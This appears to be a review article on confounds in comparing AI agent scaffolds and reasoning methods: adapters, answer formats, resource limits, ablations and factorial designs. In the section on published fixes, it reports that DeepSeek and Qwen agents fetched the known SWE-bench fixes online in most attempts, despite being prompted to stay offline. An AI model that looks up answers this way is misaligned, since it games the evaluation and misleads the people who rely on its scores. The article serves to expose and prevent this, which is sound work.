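An adapter is the code that connects an agent to a benchmark and turns the agent's output into something the benchmark can grade. SWE-bench grades a patch, a text file that lists the changed lines in a strict format. Coding agents built for the benchmark routinely produce one. A general-purpose agent may instead finish with a message that it has fixed the bug, which the grader can't use.

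Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested one such agent, OpenClaw, on 350 repair tasks in eight programming languages, using the same model, GLM 5.1, with two different adapters. The minimal adapter put the agent in the right container, sent it the bug report and asked it to write the patch in its last message. With the full adapter, the agent edited the project's files, and a program then generated the patch by comparing them with the originals.

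| Adapter | Tasks solved | Pass rate | Patches the grader couldn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 67 of 350 | 19.1 | 69.1% |
| Full | 257 of 350 | 73.4 | under 1.5% |

A patch written by hand can fail because of one wrong line number or a missing line break at the end. The grader could apply only about 108 of the minimal adapter's patches, and 67 of those, or 62%, solved the task. If the other patches would have solved tasks at the same rate, fixing the format alone would have raised the pass rate to about 62%. The other 11 points would then come from the rest of the full adapter, which also prepared the workspace, gave the agent a fuller prompt and removed stray files from the patch. This split is rough because Zheng and colleagues didn't test the parts separately.

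A researcher who wrote a quick adapter for a rival's agent could therefore beat it by 50 points without having a better method. Even a shared adapter may not remove the problem entirely. Zheng and colleagues ran four other scaffolds through their full adapter, and with GLM 5.1 all five scored between 60.9% and 73.4%. Each scaffold still needed its own code to start the agent and pass it the task. OpenClaw came first with both models tested, which may partly reflect the care that went into connecting it.

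Empty answers and patches that don't apply are signs of an adapter problem. The remedy is to collect every system's answer in the same way, from the state of the files. It also helps to send a known correct solution through each adapter and confirm that it passes.

### Answer format and benchmark instructions

The reasoning method sometimes changes the question. Map-reduce is a decomposition in which the model splits a task into subquestions, separate calls known as workers answer them, and a final call combines the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how map-reduce and two other scaffolds affect scores on safety benchmarks, which measure properties such as bias and truthfulness. Six models answered the questions directly, in a ReAct loop, with a second agent as critic, and through map-reduce.

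Averaged over four benchmarks, the ReAct loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Someone reading only these numbers might conclude that delegating work makes models less safe.

Judging from the logs, another cause was that most of the questions were multiple choice, but the step that split them up usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original questions contained markers for answer options, but no more than five of the prompts at any worker position did. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to match their replies to options the workers had not been given.

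Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. The table gives the number of safe answers to 200 questions about bias and common misconceptions.

| Model | Direct answer | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with the options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
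| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The remaining loss could come from splitting up the question or from other changes to the workers' prompts. The whole drop in the benchmark score is real for someone who deploys this exact map-reduce scaffold, but it isn't good evidence about map-reduce in general, because a small change to the prompts removes much of it.

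Question format can affect scores even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The open form raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points on a bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On MMLU, it lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open ones, so these gaps reflect the change of grader as well as the change of format.

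Errors in grading can be larger still. While testing some commercial-style frameworks, Gringras found that a fault in the answer-extraction code had created a false gap of 48 points. The way unreadable answers are scored can even reverse a result. With Gemini 3 Pro, the ReAct loop lowered multiple-choice scores by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as wrong, but raised them by 0.6 points when those answers were excluded.

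A benchmark's instructions can also disable a method. Gringras tried to include a scaffold for recursive language models, but the benchmark's restrictive system prompt suppressed the scaffold's functions in all ten cases tried with GPT-5.2. If the experiment had gone ahead, its results would have been attributed to a recursive method that wasn't running.

An evaluator can catch these problems by reading the prompt of every kind of subcall for a few questions, next to the raw answers and their grades. The prompt for any call that chooses between options needs to include those options. The evaluator should also check the logs to confirm that the method made the calls it is supposed to make.

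### Memory, processors and time

The performance of agents that run code also depends on the machine. Anthropic measured this in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, after its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the public leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark specifies an amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the hard limit, so it killed a container as soon as it went over. A brief spike in memory while the agent installed a package could end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the specified amount temporarily.

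Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The pass rate was 6 points higher with the most generous setting than with the strictest (p < 0.01). The top models on a leaderboard often differ by less than that.

Extra resources seem to affect agents' results in two ways. First, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts with strict limits to 2.1% with three times the specified resources, and to 0.5% without a cap. Between those first two settings, the pass rate changed no more than noise could explain (p = 0.40), so many of the attempts that crashed would probably have failed anyway. Second, above three times the specified resources, agents solved tasks they couldn't solve before. An agent that installs large packages or runs a heavy test suite can succeed on a big machine and fail on a small one, while an agent that uses fewer resources does equally well on both.

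Giving two scaffolds the same machine doesn't always make the comparison fair. A method that explores several branches at once needs more memory than one that works through them in order, so a tight limit would penalise it for its memory use rather than its reasoning. Killed containers and memory errors in the logs are signs of this problem. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the hard limit separately, with the limit at about three times the specification. It also recommends treating leaderboard gaps under 3 points with scepticism unless the machines match.

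Benchmark publishers have also changed their tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the new version fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of which had resource limits too tight for valid solutions to finish. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for each task and gave every task eight hours. It also adopted a rule for version numbers: when the first number changes, evaluators must rerun their agents; when the second changes, they only need to regrade old runs; and when the third changes, they can reuse old scores.

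Equal time limits can be unfair when one scaffold runs more slowly for technical reasons. When Liu and Han ran the model on their own server, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other scaffolds because of how the server reused earlier prompts, so they doubled Claude Code's time limit for those runs. Such corrections are unnecessary if the limit is long enough that almost no attempt reaches it.

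### Published fixes within the agent's reach

The fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench are public, so an agent with web access can look up the answer. Liu and Han audited 439 early attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access and found that in 312 of them (71%), the agent had fetched the published fix. In 152 cases it had cited the number of the issue or code change it was working on. Claude models did this in 4 of 445 attempts.

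The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. The two groups may have contained different tasks, so the 25-point difference doesn't isolate the benefit of retrieving the fix, but it is large enough to obscure most differences between reasoning methods. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these runs and blocked network access instead of continuing to rely on the prompt to keep agents offline.

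The test machine can also contain the answer. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their containers included later versions of the project, so an agent could read the fix in the project's history. After they removed those versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 84.7% to 76.7% on the 300 tasks in languages other than Python. GPT 5.5's score changed by about a point or less. A leak can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

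This matters particularly when evaluators compare a full product that has web search against a research method in a bare loop. The product may score higher because it can look up the fix. Evaluators should search the logs for requests to code-hosting sites and for commands that read the project's history.

Blocking the network can break tools, as it did in OpenCode, and it removes resources programmers legitimately use, such as online documentation. Liu and Han allowed access to a local copy of software packages and dropped eight tasks whose tests needed a public website. This is a sensible compromise for repair tasks with published answers. Benchmarks such as GAIA require web search, so the evaluator would have to block the pages that contain the answers instead.

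### An audit before the comparison

A good audit starts by sorting the failed attempts by how they ended: a wrong answer, an overflow, a cut-off response, a timeout, a crash or an unreadable result. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds and found that each had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models. A type of failure that recurs with the same scaffold across models probably comes from the scaffold. But a scaffold problem can also appear with one model and not another, so testing only one model can miss it. OpenCode lost 33 of the 445 tasks to the output cap with Qwen3.8-27B and none with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

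The table applies to comparisons of reasoning methods. A buyer comparing complete products should leave the context rules, output handling and tools as the vendors set them, and record what they are. In both kinds of comparison, every agent should have the same grading, test machine and access to published answers.

| Difference | Equalise | Record | Let vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Window size, and when and how the scaffold shortens the conversation | Overflows, compactions and prompt length at each step | Text that the method needs to keep, such as a plan |
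| Output cap | Cap per response, and what happens when a response reaches it | Cut responses, and whether the attempt continued | Response length below the cap |
| Time and steps | A time limit that few attempts reach, and one definition of a step | Timeouts, seconds per step and subagent calls | Steps taken within the budget |
| Tools | The set of working tools | Tool versions and errors | The model's choice of tools, and any tool the method can't run without |
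| Adapter | Task prompt, starting files and the way the benchmark collects answers | Empty answers and patches that don't apply | The agent's internal messages |
| Answer format | Access to the answer options, and the grader | Subcall prompts, raw answers and grades | How the method divides the question |
| Test machine | Guaranteed resources, hard limits and benchmark version | Killed containers and peak memory | Resource use below the limits |
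| Published fixes | Reachable websites and visible project history | Web requests and commands that read the history | Searches within the permitted material |

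## Changing one part at a time inside a single scaffold

Comparing two reasoning methods inside one scaffold is safer than equalising two separate agents, because evaluators can never be sure they have found every difference between the agents. The same code handles the prompts, tools, retries and context for both methods, so an experimenter can swap the method, or remove one part of the system, and attribute any difference in pass rate to that change. Researchers call such a removal or replacement an ablation.

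### The procedure

1. Choose a scaffold whose parts switch on and off separately. Fan and colleagues built one from scratch because many existing scaffolds tie their design choices together.
2. Decide which parts belong to each method, including anything its decision rule needs to run.
3. Freeze everything else, such as the model version, tools, context rules, retries, budget and tasks.
4. Run a plain loop in this scaffold, then put each method in its place.
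5. Read some logs to confirm that each method did what it was supposed to do.
6. Test combinations of the parts that seem most likely to affect one another.

Removing a part cleanly takes some care, because a scaffold often refers to it in several places. When Fan and colleagues removed their agent's file and search tools, they also rewrote the instructions that told the model to use them. Otherwise, the agent might have failed just because it tried to use tools it no longer had.

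### Why single removals can mislead

Suppose an agent runs the tests after every edit and also reviews its work before finishing. The pass rates in this table are invented.

| | No final review | Final review |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic tests | 50 | 60 |
| Automatic tests | 60 | 61 |

Removing either part from the full agent lowers its score by 1 point, so testing only these single removals would suggest that neither part matters much. Removing both lowers the score by 11 points. The two parts catch mostly the same mistakes, so either one alone provides most of the benefit. Adding each part separately to the bare agent overstates their combined effect, because each raises the score by 10 points, which implies a score of 70 for the full agent instead of its actual 61.

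A factorial design avoids both errors by running every combination. If k parts can each be on or off, it needs 2^k configurations, while testing the full system and removing each part in turn needs only k + 1. Three parts need 8 configurations, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. The largest model that Fan and colleagues tested cost $2.33 per task on SWE-bench Verified, or $1,165 for all 500 tasks. At that price, testing a five-part system and its single removals would cost about $7,000, and a full factorial about $37,000.

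The factorial design gives more precise estimates per run, though. Each part is on in 16 of the 32 configurations and off in the other 16, so every run helps estimate every part's average effect. Matching that precision with single removals would take 16 runs of each of the six configurations, or 96 runs in total.

With five parts, testing a well-chosen half of the combinations is enough to separate all the individual effects and all the interactions between two parts, but only if interactions among three or more parts are negligible.

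### The precedent from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, are designed to keep each update to the program's policy (its rule for choosing actions) small. TRPO explicitly limits how far the new policy can diverge from the old one. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, which removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow range. PPO achieved higher rewards, and researchers widely credited the clipping.

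In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the TRPO baselines lacked. These included rescaling the rewards, setting the network's initial weights differently and lowering the learning rate during training. The PPO paper mentioned some of them only briefly or not at all. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions, the researchers built PPO without the additions and TRPO with them.

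| | Without the additions | With additions |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO step | TRPO | TRPO+ |
| PPO step | PPO-M | PPO |

They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The additions affected rewards much more than the choice of algorithm did, and they accounted for most of PPO's lead over TRPO. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise summarises the results as showing that TRPO with the same additions matches PPO, and that PPO does just as well without clipping.

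Engstrom and colleagues also ran all 16 combinations of four of the additions on two simulated walking tasks. They tuned the learning rate separately for each combination, because a rate that suited the full version could have made the others look worse than they were.

The additions also changed how the algorithm behaved. PPO and PPO-M use the same clipping rule, but the divergence between successive policies kept rising in PPO-M, while in PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. A reasoning method could likewise behave differently in two scaffolds even if its own code is identical.

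### Planning, tools and context in one coding agent

Fan and colleagues applied this approach to coding agents. Their scaffold runs a ReAct loop, and they varied only its planning, tools and context management. They kept permissions, checks after edits and the detection of repeated commands fixed. They tested Nemotron-3 models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, along with Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B, on SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

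For each model and benchmark, the study crossed five context strategies with four context window sizes, for 20 settings. In the largest window, one more setting removed planning and another replaced the tools with a plain shell. Across all models and benchmarks, that gives 22 × 4 × 2 = 176 settings. Testing every combination would have taken 640. Because the study removed planning only in the largest window, it can't show whether planning matters more when the window is small.

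The next table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified with a window of 32,000 tokens, averaged over the four models.

| Context strategy | Mean pass rate | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None; the run stops when the window is full | 10.0 | $0.31 |
| Stubs in place of old tool results | 44.9 | $1.29 |
| Stubs, with a tool to recall the originals | 45.7 | $1.32 |
| Summaries | 46.3 | $1.02 |
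| Recallable stubs first, then summaries if needed | 45.7 | $0.94 |

Using any of the four context-management strategies added about 36 points, and the four differed by less than 2. The average gain fell to 15.9 points with a 64,000-token window, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. On Terminal-Bench it fell from 9.5 points in the smallest window to 2.8 in the largest. As the window grew, the share of unmanaged SWE-bench runs that overflowed it dropped from 78.7% to 8.7%. Fan and colleagues conclude that context management helps largely by keeping runs from ending early.

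The recall tool added almost nothing because the models rarely used it. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no model called it.

The planning and tool ablations used the last strategy in the table and a 128,000-token window. This table gives pass rates, with the mean cost per task in brackets.

| Model | Benchmark | Planning and all tools | No planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-bench Verified | 25.2 ($0.09) | 13.6 ($0.02) | 10.2 ($0.03) |
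| | Terminal-Bench | 13.5 ($0.14) | 9.0 ($0.08) | 3.4 ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-bench Verified | 44.0 ($0.34) | 46.6 ($0.25) | 42.4 ($0.35) |
| | Terminal-Bench | 28.1 ($0.28) | 28.1 ($0.38) | 23.6 ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 ($2.33) | 67.8 ($3.31) | 69.4 ($1.11) |
| | Terminal-Bench | 44.9 ($2.43) | 46.1 ($2.52) | 50.6 ($1.70) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 68.6 ($3.14) | 69.0 ($4.65) | 45.4 ($1.72) |
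| | Terminal-Bench | 37.1 ($2.22) | 39.3 ($3.71) | 43.8 ($2.75) |

Planning raised the smallest model's pass rate by 11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Without planning, half of this model's runs lasted five turns or fewer, and 68.6% ended before the agent edited any file. With planning, the median run lasted 40 turns, and 27.8% ended without an edit. The extra turns gave the model a chance to attempt a repair but also made runs more expensive.

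The two strongest models almost always reached an edit anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, planning shortened the 550B model's median run from 108 turns to 74 and Mistral's from 68 to 53, mostly by cutting repeated checks after the edit. Their pass rates hardly changed, and their costs fell by about 30%. Planning seems to have kept the weak model from stopping before it was finished and helped the strong models stop once they were.

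It is less certain that the plan itself caused this. The planning version also put a reminder in the prompt on the first turn and showed the model its current plan on every later turn. A simple instruction to continue until a file has changed might have kept the smallest model going just as well, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one. The effect was also inconsistent across models, since planning made the 120B model slightly more likely to finish without an edit.

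The effect of the tools depended on the model and the task. In the shell-only version, the smallest model kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. The 550B model did better with the shell alone, and for less than half the cost on SWE-bench Verified, because it combined several operations in one command. Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified without the other tools but gained almost 7 on Terminal-Bench, where it already used the shell for most of its work. The tools also came with automatic checks of edited files, so these differences reflect the whole interface rather than the number of tools.

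Each setting had only one run per task. Five of the table's 16 differences from the full version are statistically significant, and only one of those five concerns planning (for the smallest model on SWE-bench Verified). The mechanisms are convincing because the logs support them, but the small differences in pass rate could easily be noise.

### All 32 combinations of five components

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran the full factorial that Fan and colleagues could not afford, but on much shorter tasks. The five components were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, each a short block of text in the prompt. An agent could take at most four steps. Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from GSM8K in each of the 32 configurations.

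The next table uses HotpotQA scores, which range from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for overlapping words. Tool use alone scored 28.4 and the full agent scored 21.0. The first column of numbers shows how adding each component to tool use alone changed the score. The second shows how much each component contributed to the full agent's score, measured by removing it.

| Component | Added to tool use alone | Contribution to the full agent | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
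|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | – | +18.3 | +17.7 | +19.4 |
| Structured reasoning | −6.7 | +6.8 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Reflection | −7.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +6.5 |
| Memory | −10.4 | −4.4 | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Planning | −8.0 | −0.3 | −2.9 | −5.7 |

Structured reasoning seems to help by 6.8 points or hurt by 6.7, depending on the starting configuration. An engineer who started with the full agent and removed one part at a time would therefore keep structured reasoning, even though the best agent in the table doesn't have it.

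The Shapley value summarises a component's effects across all the configurations. It averages the component's contribution over every order in which the components could join the agent:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here, S runs over every set of the other components, |S| is the number of components in it, and f is the score. The values add up to the full agent's gain over the bare one, which is 16.3 points on HotpotQA. They divide that gain fairly, but the average of +2.8 for structured reasoning hides the change in its effect's sign.

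These HotpotQA figures come from one random seed. Liu then repeated 16 configurations with ten seeds, and tool use alone averaged 23.3, compared with 17.7 for the full agent (p = 0.023). So the full agent does seem worse. But in these repeated runs, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by only 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The best of 32 noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance, as the tool-only score was in the first run.

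The largest interaction in the data was among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score when added to tool use, but adding both left it almost unchanged. Liu estimates this interaction at 17.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 35.2, and treats it as exploratory. The half-size design described earlier could not have distinguished it from an interaction between planning and memory.

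Liu also fitted a model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount. It explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores and predicted held-out scores better than a model with pairwise interactions. Liu concludes that engineers can assess components independently. However, tool use alone accounts for about 86% of that variance, so the good fit is weak evidence that the other four components act independently. The tool-use text also contained the command for submitting an answer, so part of its large effect comes from answer format.

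On GSM8K, the best agent combined tool use, structured reasoning and reflection and scored 43%, compared with 22% for tool use alone and 24% for the full agent. In the paper's figures, adding reflection to tool use raises the score to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%. This contradicts Liu's warning that adding components one at a time would stop at tool use and miss the best combination.

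Stronger models seem less sensitive to unnecessary components. Adding reflection to tool use on HotpotQA raised Llama-3.1-70B from 36.9 to 44.1, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 39.5 and 39.8 with anywhere from one to all five components. Results also depend on how the prompts are worded. When Liu paraphrased the prompts in three ways, tool use alone always beat the full agent, but the rankings of six configurations agreed only weakly between versions. These results are good evidence against assuming that more components are better, but they provide only weak evidence about how any particular component would affect a long coding task.

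### Swapping modules through common interfaces

On–off designs can't compare five kinds of memory. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided an agent into modules for perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action. Each module receives and returns data in a fixed format, so an experimenter can, for example, replace tree of thoughts with ReAct without rewriting the memory module. They tested combinations of modules in four simulated environments.

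The largest grid comes from DeliveryBench, where the agent works as a food courier in a simulated city and is scored on its profit in dollars per hour. This part of the grid covers Qwen3.5-27B without a reflection module.

| Reasoning method | Recent steps only | ChatDB | Dynamic Cheatsheet | SimpleMem | MemoryBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 18.6 | 28.9 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 34.7 |
| Chain of thought | 25.6 | 21.3 | 33.6 | 26.5 | 41.7 |
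| Plan-and-solve | 19.4 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 34.7 |
| Debate | 26.4 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 25.9 | 34.0 |

ChatDB keeps past steps in a database, Dynamic Cheatsheet maintains a short list of lessons, and SimpleMem stores compressed summaries. MemoryBank combines records of past runs with summaries and general advice.

Of the four reasoning methods, debate has the highest profit with the simplest memory and the lowest with MemoryBank. A paper that tested them with only one kind of memory could have ranked debate first or last, depending on the memory. MemoryBank adds 15 to 16 dollars to the profits of the other three methods but only about 8 to debate's, perhaps because the debaters already correct some of the mistakes that better memory prevents. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, MemoryBank raises profits for chain of thought and debate but lowers them for ReAct and plan-and-solve.

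The effect of reflection also depends on the components it is combined with. For the 27B model, adding Reflexion raised the score of chain of thought with SimpleMem from 26.5 to 35.8, but lowered the score of ReAct with MemoryBank from 34.7 to 29.0. These results fit poorly with the paper's description of reflection as a general-purpose correction layer.

Chen and colleagues averaged the main DeliveryBench results over three runs but did not report their spread, so some of these reversals may be noise. The other environments had only seven to ten tasks each, so a single task is worth at least 10 points. The detailed tables also list identical profits for GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-9B in all twelve configurations, which seems to be a copying error because the text gives different figures for GPT-5 mini. The grid is best used to identify pairs of modules worth testing again.

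### A worked case: recursive language models

The recursive method of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab combines context management (a Python session that holds the input) with decomposition (calls to the model on pieces of that input). Switching recursion off shows what the calls add to the session. The paper's experiments with CodeAct, an agent that runs code but has the whole input in its prompt, can show whether the calls would work without the session.

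| Model and test | CodeAct with a search tool | CodeAct with model calls | Session without calls | Session with calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 22.0 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 51.0 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 38.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 24.7 | 28.4 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 24.0 | 26.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 12.7 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
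| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 38.0 | 32.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.3 | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

This is nearly a two-by-two design for each row, except that the first version of CodeAct has a search tool that the others lack.

On BrowseComp-Plus, as on CodeQA, most of GPT-5's gain comes from context management. Its inputs are 6 to 11 million tokens long, too long for GPT-5's context window. The session alone solves this problem, and adding recursion raises the score by only 3 points.

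The result is different on OOLONG. For GPT-5, adding the session alone lowers the score by 2 points and adding model calls alone raises it by 2, but adding both raises it by 18. An experimenter who tested each part separately would have discarded both. The combination probably helps because OOLONG requires a judgement about almost every line. When the input is in a variable, a few lines of code can send every entry to a model, whereas a model with the input in its prompt would have to write out each piece to pass it on. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that, without model calls, Qwen3-Coder fell back on keyword rules.

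OOLONG-Pairs falls in between. For GPT-5, the session alone adds 19 points and the calls alone add 4. Together they add 33, so about 10 points come from the interaction. The sets are small, with 50 tasks in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs, but the interaction has the same sign for both models on both tests, which makes it more believable.

Deeper recursion, where the called models can make calls of their own, has mixed effects. Going from one level to three raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 44.7 to 68.7 on BrowseComp-Plus but fell from 48.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG.

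A later replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), supports one level of recursion on hard tasks. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.0% on OOLONG alone and 42.1% with the recursive method. But when the task was simply to find one phrase in a long text, the recursive method lowered its accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. A second level of recursion hurt performance because the model kept making further calls and lost track of the answer format. Each condition had only one run of 20 samples. The baseline was the plain model, so the 42-point gain reflects the combined effect of the session and the recursion.

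*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses one model for both the main loop and the calls. This tests the decomposition more cleanly than the original mix of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

### Methods that depend on their original scaffold

Keeping the scaffold fixed can be unfair to a method whose developers tuned it together with its own prompts and tools. If the method does badly in the shared scaffold, the cause may be the loss of those prompts and tools rather than the reasoning.

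For example, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the recursive method with GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems. The model alone solved 38.7%, the recursive method 50.6%, and the recursive method with written hints on dividing up the problems 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, the three scores were 26.0%, 5.6% and 32.0%. An experimenter who transferred the method without the hints would conclude that recursion greatly worsens mathematical reasoning.

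Training can also tie a model to a scaffold. Fan and colleagues say the smallest Nemotron model called missing tools because of patterns it had learned in training. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on DeliveryBench with a plain prompt, and its profit rose from −3.1 to 5.8 dollars per hour. Adding ReAct with MemoryBank afterwards lowered the profit to 4.0. When the training included summaries of past steps, the same addition raised the profit from 5.5 to 7.1.

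But adapting the surroundings to each method brings back the original confounding. The hints for LongCoT-Mini are a decomposition written by people, and the plain model didn't receive them. With the hints, the plain model might have achieved some of the same 15-point gain without recursion.

A reasonable compromise is to report two results for each method, one from the frozen scaffold with no adaptation and one from a version adapted within limits set beforehand, with equal tuning effort for every method. Engstrom and colleagues did something like the second when they searched for a new learning rate for each combination. It also helps to reproduce the method's published score in its original scaffold before moving it. If that fails, a poor result in the new scaffold doesn't show that the move lowered the score.

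If both methods' original scaffolds are open, the experimenter can run each method in both. A method that wins in both is probably better for reasons that don't depend on the scaffold. If each method wins only in its own scaffold, a user should choose the method and scaffold as a pair. An experimenter who tests in only one frozen scaffold can't tell these cases apart. Still, a method that loses its advantage when moved to another scaffold without adaptation is a poor choice for someone who plans to add it to an existing agent without changing anything else.

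## Swapping the whole scaffold while the model stays fixed

Outsiders can rarely take a commercial scaffold apart, but they can often run one model in several complete scaffolds. The results give an estimate of how large the error in a confounded comparison of reasoning methods might be. If changing the scaffold typically moves the pass rate by 2 points, a new decomposition that beats a product by 10 points probably accounts for some of that lead. If the typical change is 10 points, it may account for none of it. The estimate is rough because scaffolds also differ in their instructions about planning and checking, so part of the gap between two scaffolds may come from the reasoning method.

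Researchers ran many of these experiments in 2026 and got very different results. Some found gaps of more than 20 points, while others found that changing the scaffold usually made about as much difference as rerunning the same system unchanged.

### The case that scaffolds matter more than models

In a May 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much between scaffolds as between models. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis and limit it to these conditions. They reason that a model receives only what the scaffold puts in its prompt, and that although a better model makes fewer mistakes, the scaffold still determines what happens after one.

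In the clearest example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so the gap between the two scaffolds was about twice the gap between the best and worst of these models. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in an open-source scaffold and 72% to 75% in one built by its developer, xAI.

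These figures come from leaderboards and company reports, so budgets and other settings may differ along with the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also collected cases in which the scaffold made a large difference, so we can't infer the typical difference from them. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also found that scores for the same model varied widely on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, and it likewise treats these differences as observational.

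Another often-quoted figure is a spread of 23.8 points among six scaffolds that ran the same set of models. Liu and Han cite it from *Harness-Bench*, apparently from an earlier version. In the October 2026 version, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven scaffolds, whose average scores ranged from 59.7 to 66.3, a spread of 6.6 points.

### Splitting the variance

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept every earlier step in the prompt and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried after errors. The full one added checks at every step, a detector for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table gives pass rates averaged over two runs, with variances in squared percentage points.

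| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

GLM-5.1, for example, averages 58.17. Its three scores differ from that average by −5.67, −1.67 and +7.33, so the variance is

(32.1 + 2.8 + 53.8) / 3 = 29.56

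The variances across scaffolds average 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average of 2.37 across models. This ratio is the paper's main evidence for the thesis.

Both averages include the interaction, as Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove for any complete grid:

average variance across scaffolds = scaffold effect + interaction

average variance across models = model effect + interaction

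The scaffolds' average scores are 53.17, 58.00 and 63.17, and their variance, 16.67, is the scaffold effect. The variance of the models' averages, 0.56, is the model effect. The interaction is therefore 18.48 − 16.67 = 1.81, and 2.37 − 0.56 gives the same result. The scaffold accounts for 88% of the total variance in the grid, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

Most of the 2.37 squared points in the denominator of the headline ratio is therefore interaction. Zhang and colleagues define "MV" (model variance) to include the interaction, but their formula for splitting the total leaves it out of MV. Excluding the interaction from both the model and scaffold variances would make the ratio about 30 instead of 7.8. A paper that reports such a ratio needs to state which version it uses, and separate shares for model, scaffold and interaction are easier to interpret.

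### Testing the grid

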